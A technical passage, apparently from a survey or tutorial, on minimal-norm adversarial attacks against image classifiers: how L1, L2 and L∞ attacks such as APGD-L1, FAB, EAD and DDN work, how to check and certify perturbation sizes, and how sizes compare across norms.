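### Projecting onto the L1 ball and the box together

Using this approach for L1 takes many steps, because the best L1 step for a linear loss changes only one feature. Changing 100 features therefore takes at least 100 gradient computations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) calls this form of projected gradient descent "highly inefficient" and proposes SLIDE, the sparse L1 descent attack. At each step, SLIDE changes a fixed share of the features, those with the steepest slopes. It did better than the one-feature version and was competitive with EAD, which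 takes more computation.

The second difficulty is returning to the permitted region after a step. Suppose three pixels start at (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the L1 budget is 0.6, and a step produces the changes (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is fully white. Projecting onto the L1 ball means finding the nearest perturbation within the budget. This is the same soft thresholding as in EAD, except that the threshold is set so that the changes add up to the budget, rather than fixed in advance.

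Here the threshold is 0.3, which gives pixel changes of (0.5, 0.1, 0). Clipping then reduces the first change to 0.1. The table compares this result with two alternatives, for a margin that falls by 4, 2 and 2 per unit increase in the first, second and third pixels, respectively.

| Method | Changes | L1 size | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
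| Clip, then project onto the ball | (0.067, 0.367, 0.167) | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Project onto both at once | (0.1, 0.35, 0.15) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The first method leaves two thirds of the budget unused. The projection assigns most of the budget to a change that the box doesn't allow, and clipping removes the excess without redistributing it to the other pixels. The second method uses the full budget but shrinks the first pixel's change, although that pixel is the most valuable. The joint projection subtracts a single threshold (here 0.05) from every change and caps each result at the largest change the box allows. Sorting the values is a quick way to find the right threshold.

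Croce and Hein use the joint projection in APGD-L1, an attack for a fixed L1 budget. APGD-L1 also adapts the number of features it changes per step during the search, whereas SLIDE changes a fixed share. The joint projection matters less for L2. An L2 perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 0.009, so few values reach the edge of the valid range. An L1 budget of 12 spread evenly over 50 values changes each by 0.24, so many of them will reach it.

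Finding a minimal size with APGD-L1 takes a halving search over budgets, which multiplies the computation by the number of budgets.

### Attacks that cover several norms

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches directly for the smallest perturbation under the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. Like DeepFool, it approximates the network with a linear model and moves to the nearest decision boundary of that model. Unlike DeepFool, it computes this projection exactly under the box constraint on input values, and it adds three ways of staying close to the original input.

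FAB projects both the current point and the original input onto the boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original's projection is small when the current point is already close to the boundary, because the linear model is only accurate near the current point. After a success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there, which lets it follow the decision boundary inwards. At the end, it searches along the straight line between the best perturbed input and the original.

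This last search needs only three runs of the network and would help after almost any attack. Suppose the margin is 2 at the original input and −0.2 at the adversarial one. If the margin falls linearly in between, it reaches zero after 2/2.2, or 91%, of the distance, so a perturbation of size 0.5 shrinks to about 0.455. (The formula in the paper has a sign error in its denominator and, taken literally, would move the point further out.)

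FAB also restarts from random points around the input. The two-feature ReLU network from the exact calculations shows why restarting can matter more than any refinement. Every attack that starts at the original input and follows the gradient ends at (1, 0), with an L2 size of 1, while the true minimum is 0.671. FAB's next run starts at a random point half as far from the input as the best result so far, which here is a distance of 0.5. A third of the points at that distance switch on the second ReLU. From one of them, (0.3, 0.4), a single FAB step reaches about (0.372, 0.564), which has a size of 0.676, less than 1% above the minimum.

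Croce and Hein tested the additions separately on a digit network trained against L∞ attacks, and each one improved on DeepFool. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change the perturbation FAB finds. The same multiplication can make an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy fail completely. At a margin of 110, the slope of that loss is about e⁻¹¹⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack doesn't move.

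FMN, the attack by Pintor and colleagues, adjusts its budget much as DDN does, but it projects onto the ball for the chosen norm, which can be L0, L1, L2 or L∞. It also uses a first-order estimate of the budget, which avoids the dozens of steps that DDN may need to reach the right scale.

### Choosing an attack and its settings

Croce and Hein argue that no approximate attack can be best in every setting, because the result depends on the running time, the network and the dataset. For example, the second-order attack of Beuzeville and colleagues performed best on only one of their three networks. It is therefore sensible to run at least two attacks that work differently and keep the smallest result for each image. Each result is an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, so the smallest result is the tightest bound.

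For L2, DDN is a good first attack because it is fast, and FAB with restarts or Carlini and Wagner's penalty method may then find a smaller perturbation. For L1, one can run EAD with several values of β and the L1 selection rule, along with either FAB or repeated runs of APGD-L1. For L∞, FAB and FMN are both suitable. These attacks date from 2016 to 2021 and are better treated as a minimum standard, since newer ones may find smaller perturbations.

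By default, a penalty attack tries 9 values of c, starting at 0.001, with 1,000 steps for each. Chen and colleagues use the same settings for EAD. If the search multiplies c by ten after each failure and the right value is about 30, it takes six runs to reach 100, where the attack first succeeds. The remaining three runs each halve the search interval, which narrows c only to an interval about 11 wide. Robustly trained networks often need a high c, so starting higher or allowing more runs is worthwhile for them.

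Penalty attacks also have a confidence setting, κ, which makes the loss keep falling until the target class leads by κ. Attackers raise it when a perturbation also has to fool a network that they can't inspect. Chen and colleagues made adversarial images of digits using an ordinary network, then tested them on a network trained with defensive distillation, an early defence. With κ = 0, few of the images fooled the second network. EAD's success rate rose to nearly 99% at κ = 50, and Carlini and Wagner's attack reached nearly 88% at κ = 40. A positive κ makes the perturbation larger than the original network requires, so κ should be zero when the aim is to find the smallest perturbation.

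Projection attacks require setting other parameters instead of c. DDN has a step length and a percentage by which to adjust the budget, and both have to suit the scale of the inputs. FAB mainly requires choosing the number of iterations and restarts. Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations with 100 restarts would take 30,000 passes per image.

Brightness levels in a valid image must also be whole numbers, but most attacks ignore this until the end. Rounding matters more for L2 than for L1. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed each value by 0.0044 on average, just over one brightness level (0.0039), so rounding noticeably changes the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner round the finished image and, if necessary, search the neighbouring valid images for a better one. Rony and colleagues suggest rounding in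 every iteration instead.

The table lists common signs of a poor choice.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every c fails, or only the largest succeeds | The search starts too low, or the gradient is zero | A higher starting c and more runs, after checking the gradient |
| The margin is far below zero at the result | Cross-entropy in a penalty, a positive κ or steps that are too long | The raw-score loss with κ = 0, then a search along the line back to the input |
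| Doubling the number of steps still reduces the size | The run stopped too early | More steps, or a better starting budget |
| An L1 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly | No thresholding, or a very small β | Soft thresholding and a larger β |
| A larger β increases the L1 size | The threshold removes useful changes | A smaller β |
| A failed L1 attack has used only part of its budget | Projection onto the ball followed by clipping | Joint projection |
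| One restart finds a much smaller perturbation than the rest | Most runs end at a more distant part of the boundary | More restarts and a second attack |
| Rounding restores the correct answer | The result lies too close to the boundary | Rounding during the search |

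## Checking whether a reported perturbation is minimal

Anyone who reports that an image's smallest perturbation has an L2 size of 0.5 makes two claims. One is that some perturbation of size 0.5 changes the decision, which takes one run of the network to check. The other is that nothing smaller does, and for a large network usually nobody can prove it. A tester can still try to refute it, starting with the cheapest attempts:

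1. Reload the saved image and confirm that it is valid and misclassified.
2. Shrink the perturbation along its own direction.
3. Rerun the attack with more steps and from other starting points.
4. Run an attack that works differently, in the same norm.
5. Compare the smallest size found with a certified lower bound.

### Is it valid, and is it the best point the attack found?

The tester should use the saved image file, because rounding to whole brightness levels can undo a perturbation that worked in memory. Every pixel value must lie in the valid range, and the network must classify the original correctly and the altered image incorrectly. If the deployed system compresses or filters images before classifying them, the test must include that step. The tester then recomputes the perturbation's size from the two files, since the same perturbation has a size 255 times larger in brightness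 levels than on a 0-to-1 scale.

A reported size can also be too large because the attack code discards a smaller perturbation that worked. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point of a projected gradient search even when only an earlier point had fooled the network. A small wrapper can record every input the attack tries and keep the successful one with the smallest perturbation.

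### Shrinking along one direction

If x and x + δ are both valid images, so is every point x + tδ between them. Under L1, L2 and L∞, the size of tδ is t times the size of δ. The tester can therefore halve the interval between the last t that failed and the last that succeeded, and ten runs of the network locate a crossing to within 0.1% of the original size. The decision can change more than once along the line, so it is worth trying twenty or so evenly spaced points first. (Under L0 shrinking achieves nothing, and the tester restores changed pixels one at a time instead.)

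A perturbation that passes this test can still be far from minimal, because the test covers only one direction. In the two-feature ReLU network from the exact calculations, the perturbation (1, 0) reaches the decision boundary exactly, so it can't be shrunk. Its L2 size is 1, while the minimum is 0.671, in the direction (0.3, 0.6).

Computing one gradient at the shrunken point gives a stricter test. At a smooth L2 minimum, each feature's change is proportional to the margin's slope for that feature, except for features at the edge of their range. At an L1 minimum, no feature that can still move in its harmful direction has a steeper slope than a feature the attack has changed partway. The four-feature linear classifier's L2 solution, (−0.32, −0.16, −0.16, −0.08), fails the L1 test because the slopes are 4, 2, 2 and 1. Its L1 size is 0.72, while the minimum is 0.5. But (1, 0) passes both tests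 because it is the best point in its neighbourhood. A minimum at a kink can fail the tests, so a failure is a reason to search again but doesn't prove that the perturbation isn't minimal.

### More steps, or another attack?

Croce and colleagues compared their search over linear regions with gradient attacks on 500 handwritten digits. The network came from a public challenge to attackers and had been trained against L∞ attacks. They tested it against perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 2.

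| Attack | Digits still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, one start | 81.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 10,000 steps | 65.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 steps | 64.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10,000 starts | 53.6% |
| Region search | 3.2% |

An attack can converge without finding the smallest perturbation. Running Carlini and Wagner's attack for ten times as many steps lowered the accuracy by less than a point, so a tester who had run only that attack would have thought it had converged. Yet nearly all the digits had much smaller adversarial perturbations than those it found. Restarts helped more than extra steps, and a different method helped far more than either.

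On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack with 100,000 steps came slightly closer on average than the region search to the best result of any attack (0.4 percentage points away, compared with 0.6).

The second attack should minimise the same norm as the first. Otherwise its result has to be converted, and the converted size is usually too large. The second attack should also search differently, because two attacks that both start at the original image and follow the gradient tend to reach the same part of the boundary.

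### Finding out why an attack failed

When an attack returns nothing, or a surprisingly large perturbation, the cause is often technical. Pintor and colleagues turn six known causes into automatic checks on fixed-budget attacks. Two of them come before the attack:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error. The usual remedy is to replace the faulty component's derivative with that of a function that returns its input unchanged.
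- The loss is erratic. They evaluate it at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and raise a warning if it changes by 10% or more on average. Averaging the loss over random variations of the input helps.

The other four come afterwards:

- The attack succeeded along the way but returned a failed point.
- The loss was still falling. The warning threshold is a drop in the last ten steps of at least 1% of the loss's whole range during the attack.
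- The perturbation fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on size.

The last check is the most informative, because an adversarial example certainly exists when the perturbation has no size limit. Any valid image that the network puts in another class is one. An attack that can't find one is stuck, and a different loss may help. For a penalty attack, the equivalent check is to drop the size term and minimise the loss alone. Even if none of the six checks reveals a problem, a stronger attack may still succeed.

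**Poor L1 steps.** Croce and Hein show that the best L1 step for a linear loss inside the box moves pixel values to their extremes, steepest slope first, until the budget runs out. In a random image, a value has on average half the range available in the useful direction, so a budget of 12 covers roughly 24 values or somewhat more. An attack that changes one value at a time therefore changes far too few per step at first. SLIDE changes a fixed share of the values at each step. On CIFAR-10, a share of 1% worked best on average, but the best share differed between networks. If the result changes a lot when the tester varies this share, the steps are probably limiting the attack. APGD-L1 starts with a share of 20% and adapts it. It also spends the first 60% of its steps in larger L1 balls, first three times and then twice the size of the target ball, because the best points often lie on thin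 edges of the target region and are easier to approach from outside.

An L1 attack that ignores the box constraint when it projects onto the L1 ball, then clips the image to the valid range, can leave much of its budget unused. The final image is still valid, so a validity check won't reveal the problem. The tester should compare the perturbation's L1 size after clipping with the budget.

When the penalty weight c is too small, a squared-L2 attack usually stops short of the boundary, while a pure L1 attack may return no change, which can look like the result of a zero gradient. Rerunning the attack at half and double the chosen c shows whether the perturbation's size depends on it.

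Croce and Hein tested a network that classified 79.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and was known to have masked gradients. At an L1 limit of 12, FAB reduced its accuracy to 78.9%, the elastic-net attack to 44.9% and APGD-L1 to 41.4%. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores, reduced it to 20.2%. A test that uses only gradients can therefore miss most of the weakness, so at least one attack in the set should work without them.

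These failures have led to some badly inflated claims. At the same L1 limit, Croce and Hein's combined attacks reduced one defence's accuracy from the published 59.6% to 7.6%. For another defence, the published accuracy was 81.2% and they measured 15.1%, although they had to retrain that network from its authors' code.

### How close attacks came to known minima

The most direct way to judge an attack is to run it where the true minimum is known. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack this way on small digit-recognition networks with three layers of 24 units. They used ten images and nine wrong target classes for each, for a total of 90 cases per network and norm. The attack supplied an initial perturbation, and the exact solver Reluplex then searched until the largest size it had ruled out and the smallest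 that worked differed by less than 0.001.

Reluplex often ran out of time. The table covers only the cases it finished.

| Network | Norm | Finished | Average size, attack | Average true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Training on attacked images | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
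| Training on attacked images | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because six cases are too few. The other rows suggest that the attack was usually close to the minimum, but the finished cases were probably the easier ones. On the ordinary network under L1, the attack's perturbations averaged 7.55 over all 90 cases, nearly four times their average over the six that finished. The study also has no L2 results, although the attack was originally an L2 attack, so it can't show whether a linear or a quadratic objective brings attackers closer to the minimum.

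Some gaps were much larger than the averages suggest. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The large gaps also clustered by image. For one picture of a 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target. With only ten images, a few such pictures can change the averages considerably.

In the worst cases, gradient descent started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the true minimum made it converge there, but small random steps didn't help much. Restarts are therefore not guaranteed to find the true minimum, even on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

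The same data give a rare proof that a defence worked. In the 35 cases that finished on both networks under L∞, training on attacked images raised the average minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. An estimate from the attack alone would have been 4.3. But the minimum became smaller in seven of the 35 cases.

### Scoring attacks when the minimum is unknown

On larger networks, the best available reference is the smallest perturbation that any of many attacks finds for each image. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks this way, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. (Each fixed-budget attack searched for its smallest successful budget within that limit.)

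Their optimality index compares areas under the curve of accuracy against ε. Let ρ be the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ the size at which the best results together bring the accuracy to zero. The index is

> (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best-result curve)

with both areas taken from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds nothing below ε₀ scores 0.

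Suppose the best sizes for three correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and one attack finds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then ε₀ is 0.5. The best sizes are below ε₀ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.5. The attack's sizes are below it by 0.3 and 0.1, and the third counts as 0 because it exceeds ε₀, so the total is 0.4. The index is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If the third image were much more robust, with a best size of 2 and an attack result of 2.4, the index would be 3.4/3.5, or 97%, although the attack's relative errors would be the same. A score of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the perturbations are within 3% of the best ones.

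On five CIFAR-10 networks, the highest average score was 93.2% for L1, by PDPGD, and 92.9% for L2, shared by DDN and APGD. APGD-L1 reached 90.9% and the elastic-net attack 70%. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally takes many thousands of steps to search for c, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten that search to stay within the limit on passes. Its score is therefore a poor guide to what it finds with more time.

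Two programs with the same name can also perform very differently. The original APGD-L1 scored 90.9%, but the version in another library scored about 26%. That version restarted five times at each budget and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L2, one version of APGD scored 95.9% and another 36.2%, and the two used different losses. A tester should therefore record the library and settings along with the attack's name.

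### Combining attacks under a query limit

No single attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so each one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Scionis and colleagues therefore choose a combination of attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. Their pool has seven methods, with random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure repeatedly adds the passes that raise the index most per pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

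With 12,000 passes, the L1 combination uses more than three quarters for restarts and none for targeted runs. The L2 combination uses a third for restarts and slightly more than a third for targeted runs. A tester with limited time could likewise use more random starts for L1 and a mixture of random starts and target classes for L2.

Scionis and colleagues compared the combinations with AutoAttack. The table shows the number of networks, out of 13, on which each combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

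| Comparison | Passes | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve | 4,000 | 8 | 12 |
| Whole curve | 12,000 | 13 | 12 |
| Customary ε only | 12,000 | 10 | 13 |

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so its curves were drawn by running it at ten values and joining the points with straight lines. Its L1 and L2 scores on whole curves therefore contain some interpolation error, and the comparison at the customary ε is fairer. At that ε, the combinations lowered accuracy by more than AutoAttack did, on average by 1.5 points in L2 and 0.6 points in L1. The combinations also used more computation in L2, with 12,000 passes per image compared with between 372 and 7,006 for AutoAttack, depending on the network.

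Whole curves also show when a ranking of defences depends on ε. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one network trained against L∞ attacks keeps 70.3% accuracy, while another trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks keeps 58.9%. At larger limits, the second network overtakes the first. Scionis and colleagues also score each defence by the area under its curve, relative to the area under the curve they get by taking the most robust defence for each image. The second network scores 60.4% and the first 59.5%.

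Since more passes can only lower a curve, they suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. This saves time but doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, because both curves are based on upper bounds and a better attack might lower the established defence's curve further. The best result from a pool of attacks is still an upper bound, however large the pool. This pool contains only gradient attacks, so it can badly overstate the robustness of a network with masked gradients.

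### Lower bounds from random noise

Only a certificate can limit how far the true minimum lies below the smallest perturbation an attack has found. Exact solvers provide one for small networks. For large networks, a common method is randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, uses the original network to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

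Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the correct label. A small perturbation barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change p only slightly, and the smoothed answer stays correct as long as p is above one half. The type of noise determines the norm in which the guarantee holds.

| Noise on each feature | Norm | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with standard deviation σ | L2 | σ × Φ⁻¹(p) |
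| Uniform between −λ and λ | L1 | 2λ × (p − ½) |
| Laplace with scale b | L1 | b × ln(1 / (2(1 − p))) |

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.977, it is 2.

For uniform noise, the copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Shifting feature i by δᵢ moves a share |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the cube outside its old position. Shifting all the features moves a share of at most the L1 size divided by 2λ, so p can fall by at most that much. The density of Laplace noise changes by at most a factor of e for each L1 distance of b, so the probability of an error can grow by at most a factor of e^(L1 size/b). Gaussian density depends on L2 distance, and the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation.

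The four-feature linear classifier has such a boundary, and symmetric noise does not move it. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2, the margin has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so p is 0.977 and the certified L2 size is 0.4, which is the exact minimum. For L1, where the minimum is 0.5, the certified size is 0.41 with uniform noise at λ = 0.5 and 0.37 with Laplace noise at b = 0.25. Widening the uniform noise to λ = 1 raises the certified size to 0.47. The Gaussian certificate also covers L1 perturbations up to 0.4, because a perturbation's L2 size never exceeds its L1 size.

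The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. In the L2 example, at 99.9% confidence, the tester would typically certify about 0.35 with 1,000 noisy copies and about 0.39 with 100,000.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The tester therefore has to attack the smoothed classifier too, for instance by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, so that the certificate's lower bound and the attack's upper bound apply to the same minimum.

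The sampling also limits how large a certificate can be. Even if the network labels all 100,000 copies correctly, the tester can claim only that p is at least 0.99993. The certified size is then at most about 3.8σ for Gaussian noise, λ for uniform noise and 8.9b for Laplace noise. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 is enough if the network labels 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly, and a network can learn to tolerate that much noise on many images. Certifying the usual L1 limit of 12 would require uniform noise of at least ±12, or Laplace noise with a scale of about 1.35, on pixel values that range only from 0 to 1. Such noise leaves so little of the image intact that these L1 certificates are far smaller than the sizes researchers usually use for L1 attacks.

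## Comparing perturbation sizes across objectives

Chen and colleagues ran an L2 attack and an elastic-net (EAD) attack on CIFAR-10. The L2 attack's perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.392, and the EAD attack's had an average L1 size of 6.07. Measured in L1, the L2 attack's perturbations average 13.6, more than twice the EAD figure. Measured in L2, the EAD perturbations average 0.613, 56% above the L2 attack's figure. Each attack finds the smaller perturbations in its own norm, so comparing 0.392 with 6.07 doesn't show which attack's perturbations are smaller.

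### Bounds from one norm to another

For any perturbation of d coordinates,

> L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1, L2 ≤ √d × L∞ and L1 ≤ √d × L2

The L1, L2 and L∞ sizes of a perturbation are equal when only one coordinate changes, and furthest apart when every coordinate changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, and changing one of them by 8/255 gives a size of 0.031 in all three norms. Changing every value by 8/255 leaves the L∞ size at 0.031, but multiplies the L2 size by √d, or about 55, to 1.74 and the L1 size by d to 96.4.

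The table shows how large a perturbation can be in the other norms under each of the customary CIFAR-10 limits.

| Limit | Largest L1 | Largest L2 | Largest L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 of 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

(The 3.46 comes from twelve values that each change by 1, the most the box constraint allows.) Each limit permits some perturbations that the other two forbid, so none is the strictest.

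The smallest successful perturbations obey the same inequalities. If the L2 minimum at some input is 0.5, the L1 minimum lies between 0.5 and 27.7. It can't be larger than 27.7 because the perturbation that attains the L2 minimum has an L1 size of at most that, and it can't be smaller than 0.5 because any perturbation with an L1 size below 0.5 would also have an L2 size below 0.5. By the same reasoning, the L∞ minimum lies between 0.009 and 0.5, though ranges like these are rarely narrow enough to be much help.

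*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend theoretical results from L2 to L1 and L∞, at the price of rescaling the limit by up to √d. That is harmless in a proof about how quantities grow. In practice, it can weaken a guarantee by a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10, and by a factor of 518 on a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. (The paper's general formula for two arbitrary norms has the sign of an exponent reversed, but its inequalities for L1, L2 and L∞ are correct.)

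### Effective support

Anyone who has the perturbation itself can compute all of its norms and doesn't need the bounds. The effective support, which is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, then gives the exact conversion:

> L1 = √(effective support) × L2

The effective support equals 1 when only one coordinate changes, and it equals the number of changed coordinates when they all change by the same magnitude. Otherwise it lies between these two values. For the four-feature linear classifier, the L1 solution (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) has an effective support of 1. The L2 solution (−0.32, −0.16, −0.16, −0.08) changes all four features but has an effective support of only 3.24, because the first feature changes more than the others.

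Multiplying a perturbation by a constant doesn't change its effective support, so it is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. But it can be high even when one value changes far more than the rest. If one value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 1 and the other 3,071 change by 0.01, the effective support is about 769, though the perturbation would look much less even than that to a viewer. A paper should therefore report the largest single change alongside the effective support.

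### Three attacks on three datasets

Chen and colleagues' 2017 experiments are still a useful illustration because they measured every perturbation in three norms. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from the digit set and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. The rows below give averages for one randomly chosen wrong class per image, and cover only attacks that always succeeded. The "L∞" attack is the iterative fast gradient sign method, the "L2" attack is Carlini and Wagner's, and the "L1" attack is EAD with β = 0.001, which returned the successful perturbation with the smallest L1 size.

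| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Effective support (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L1 | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 | 41 |
| Digits | L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 | 130 |
| Digits | L∞ | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 | 420 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 6.066 | 0.613 | 0.17 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 | 2,400 |
| ImageNet | L1 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 | 650 |
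| ImageNet | L2 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.03 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.01 | 173,000 |

The last column divides the squared average L1 size by the squared average L2 size, which can differ from the average effective support of individual perturbations. If two perturbations both have an L2 size of 1 and their L1 sizes are 1 and 100, their effective supports are 1 and 10,000. The average of those is about 5,000, but the column's method gives about 2,550. The column is precise enough to distinguish 650 from 108,000, but not reliable for much finer distinctions.

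An ImageNet photograph at this network's resolution has 268,203 values. By this estimate, the L2 attack spread its change over about 40% of them and the L1 attack over about 0.25%.

The choice of objective matters more for larger images, and more when perturbations are measured in L1 than in L2. Measured in L1, the L2 attack's perturbations are 1.6 times as large as the L1 attack's on digits, 2.2 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as large on ImageNet. Measured in L2, the L1 attack's perturbations are 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3 times as large as the L2 attack's on the same three datasets.

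Some of that growth probably comes from the settings. EAD used the same β, 0.001, on all three datasets, and at each step it resets any change smaller than β to zero. The L2 attack changed each value by an average of 0.029 on digits, 0.0044 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0009 on ImageNet. So β is much smaller than a typical change on digits but larger than a typical change on ImageNet, where it pushes much harder towards sparsity. The networks and images also differ between datasets.

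An L2 perturbation can also be more spread out than the L2 objective requires. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who see only the predicted class and have to find a direction by random trial. Its method takes the perturbation that such an attack has found, repeatedly resets random sets of coordinates to zero, and records whether the classifier still makes a mistake. It then permanently removes the changes that seem to matter least. On handwritten digits, this left 47% of the pixels untouched, with an L2 size 8.1% lower than that of competing attacks with the same number of queries. Deleting any change reduces the L2 size, so if an attacker can delete changes and still succeed, the perturbation wasn't an L2 minimum. A perturbation can therefore be widely spread because the search stopped before reaching that minimum.

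### Do L1 attacks need concentrated changes?

EAD's ImageNet perturbations concentrate on a few hundred values, but less concentrated perturbations of the same L1 size might work too. Shirian and colleagues tested this with capped attacks. They used an L1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, and lowered the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success under some cap of 32/255 or less.

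At the lowest cap that met this threshold, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. This figure is high partly because the threshold excludes anything below 95%. The median cap is more informative: it was 8/255, and rose to 32/255 when Shirian and colleagues required 99% instead of 95%.

The uncapped attacks were also weaker than they could have been. On one ImageNet network, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. An uncapped attacker can use every perturbation that a capped one can, so the uncapped search missed some that would have worked. At the selected cap of 4/255, the success rate was 67.25%, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but 85% of the best rate. The retained share of success therefore describes particular attack programs, and the share for a perfect attacker may be lower.

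A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it makes smaller perturbations. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation and gave an uncapped attack exactly that budget on the same image. These are the medians for APGD-L1.

| Dataset | Attack | Largest single change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncapped | 0.306 | 37 |
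| CIFAR-10 | Capped at 16/255 | 0.063 | 90 |
| ImageNet | Uncapped | 0.457 | 215 |
| ImageNet | Capped at 4/255 | 0.016 | 1,770 |

The uncapped attack succeeded on 99% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97% of these ImageNet images, so nearly all of them have at least two very different perturbations of the same L1 size that fool the network.

Part of the rise in effective support follows from arithmetic. The squared L2 size is at most the L1 size times the largest change, so the effective support is at least the L1 size divided by the largest change. A perturbation that uses the full L1 budget of 20 under a cap of 4/255 therefore has an effective support of at least 1,275. The cap guarantees a wide spread, and the experiment shows that the attack can still succeed.

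This doesn't contradict the sparse L1 solutions for linear classifiers, because a fixed budget is usually larger than the minimum. The four-feature classifier has an L1 minimum of 0.5, which rises to 0.7 if each feature's change is capped at 0.3. An attack with a budget of 0.7 therefore succeeds with or without the cap, while one with a budget of 0.6 succeeds only without it. How much a cap reduces the success rate depends on how far the budget exceeds the minimum.

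Shirian and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they doubled the L1 budget, the lowest adequate cap fell in 10 of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight.

The attacker has to apply the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10, FMN's L1 attack succeeded about 92% of the time when it applied the 16/255 cap at every step, but 4% of the time when it clipped only the finished perturbation.

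Networks trained on attacked images were much more sensitive to the cap. Across eight combinations of attack and network, the median cap that kept 95% of the attacks' success was 64/255, eight times the median for ordinary networks.

| Network's training | Dataset | Lowest adequate cap, APGD-L1 | Lowest adequate cap, SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against L1 | CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| Against L1, L2 and L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 64/255 |
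| Against L∞ | CIFAR-10 | no cap | 64/255 |
| Against L∞ | ImageNet | no cap | 4/255 |

For the two L∞-trained networks, APGD-L1 needed to run with no cap on the size of its changes. This makes sense because if the cap is no higher than the L∞ limit used in training, the network has already trained against every perturbation the cap permits. The exception, SLIDE's cap of 4/255 on ImageNet, is weak evidence because even without a cap SLIDE succeeded on only 6% of those images, compared with 21% for APGD-L1.

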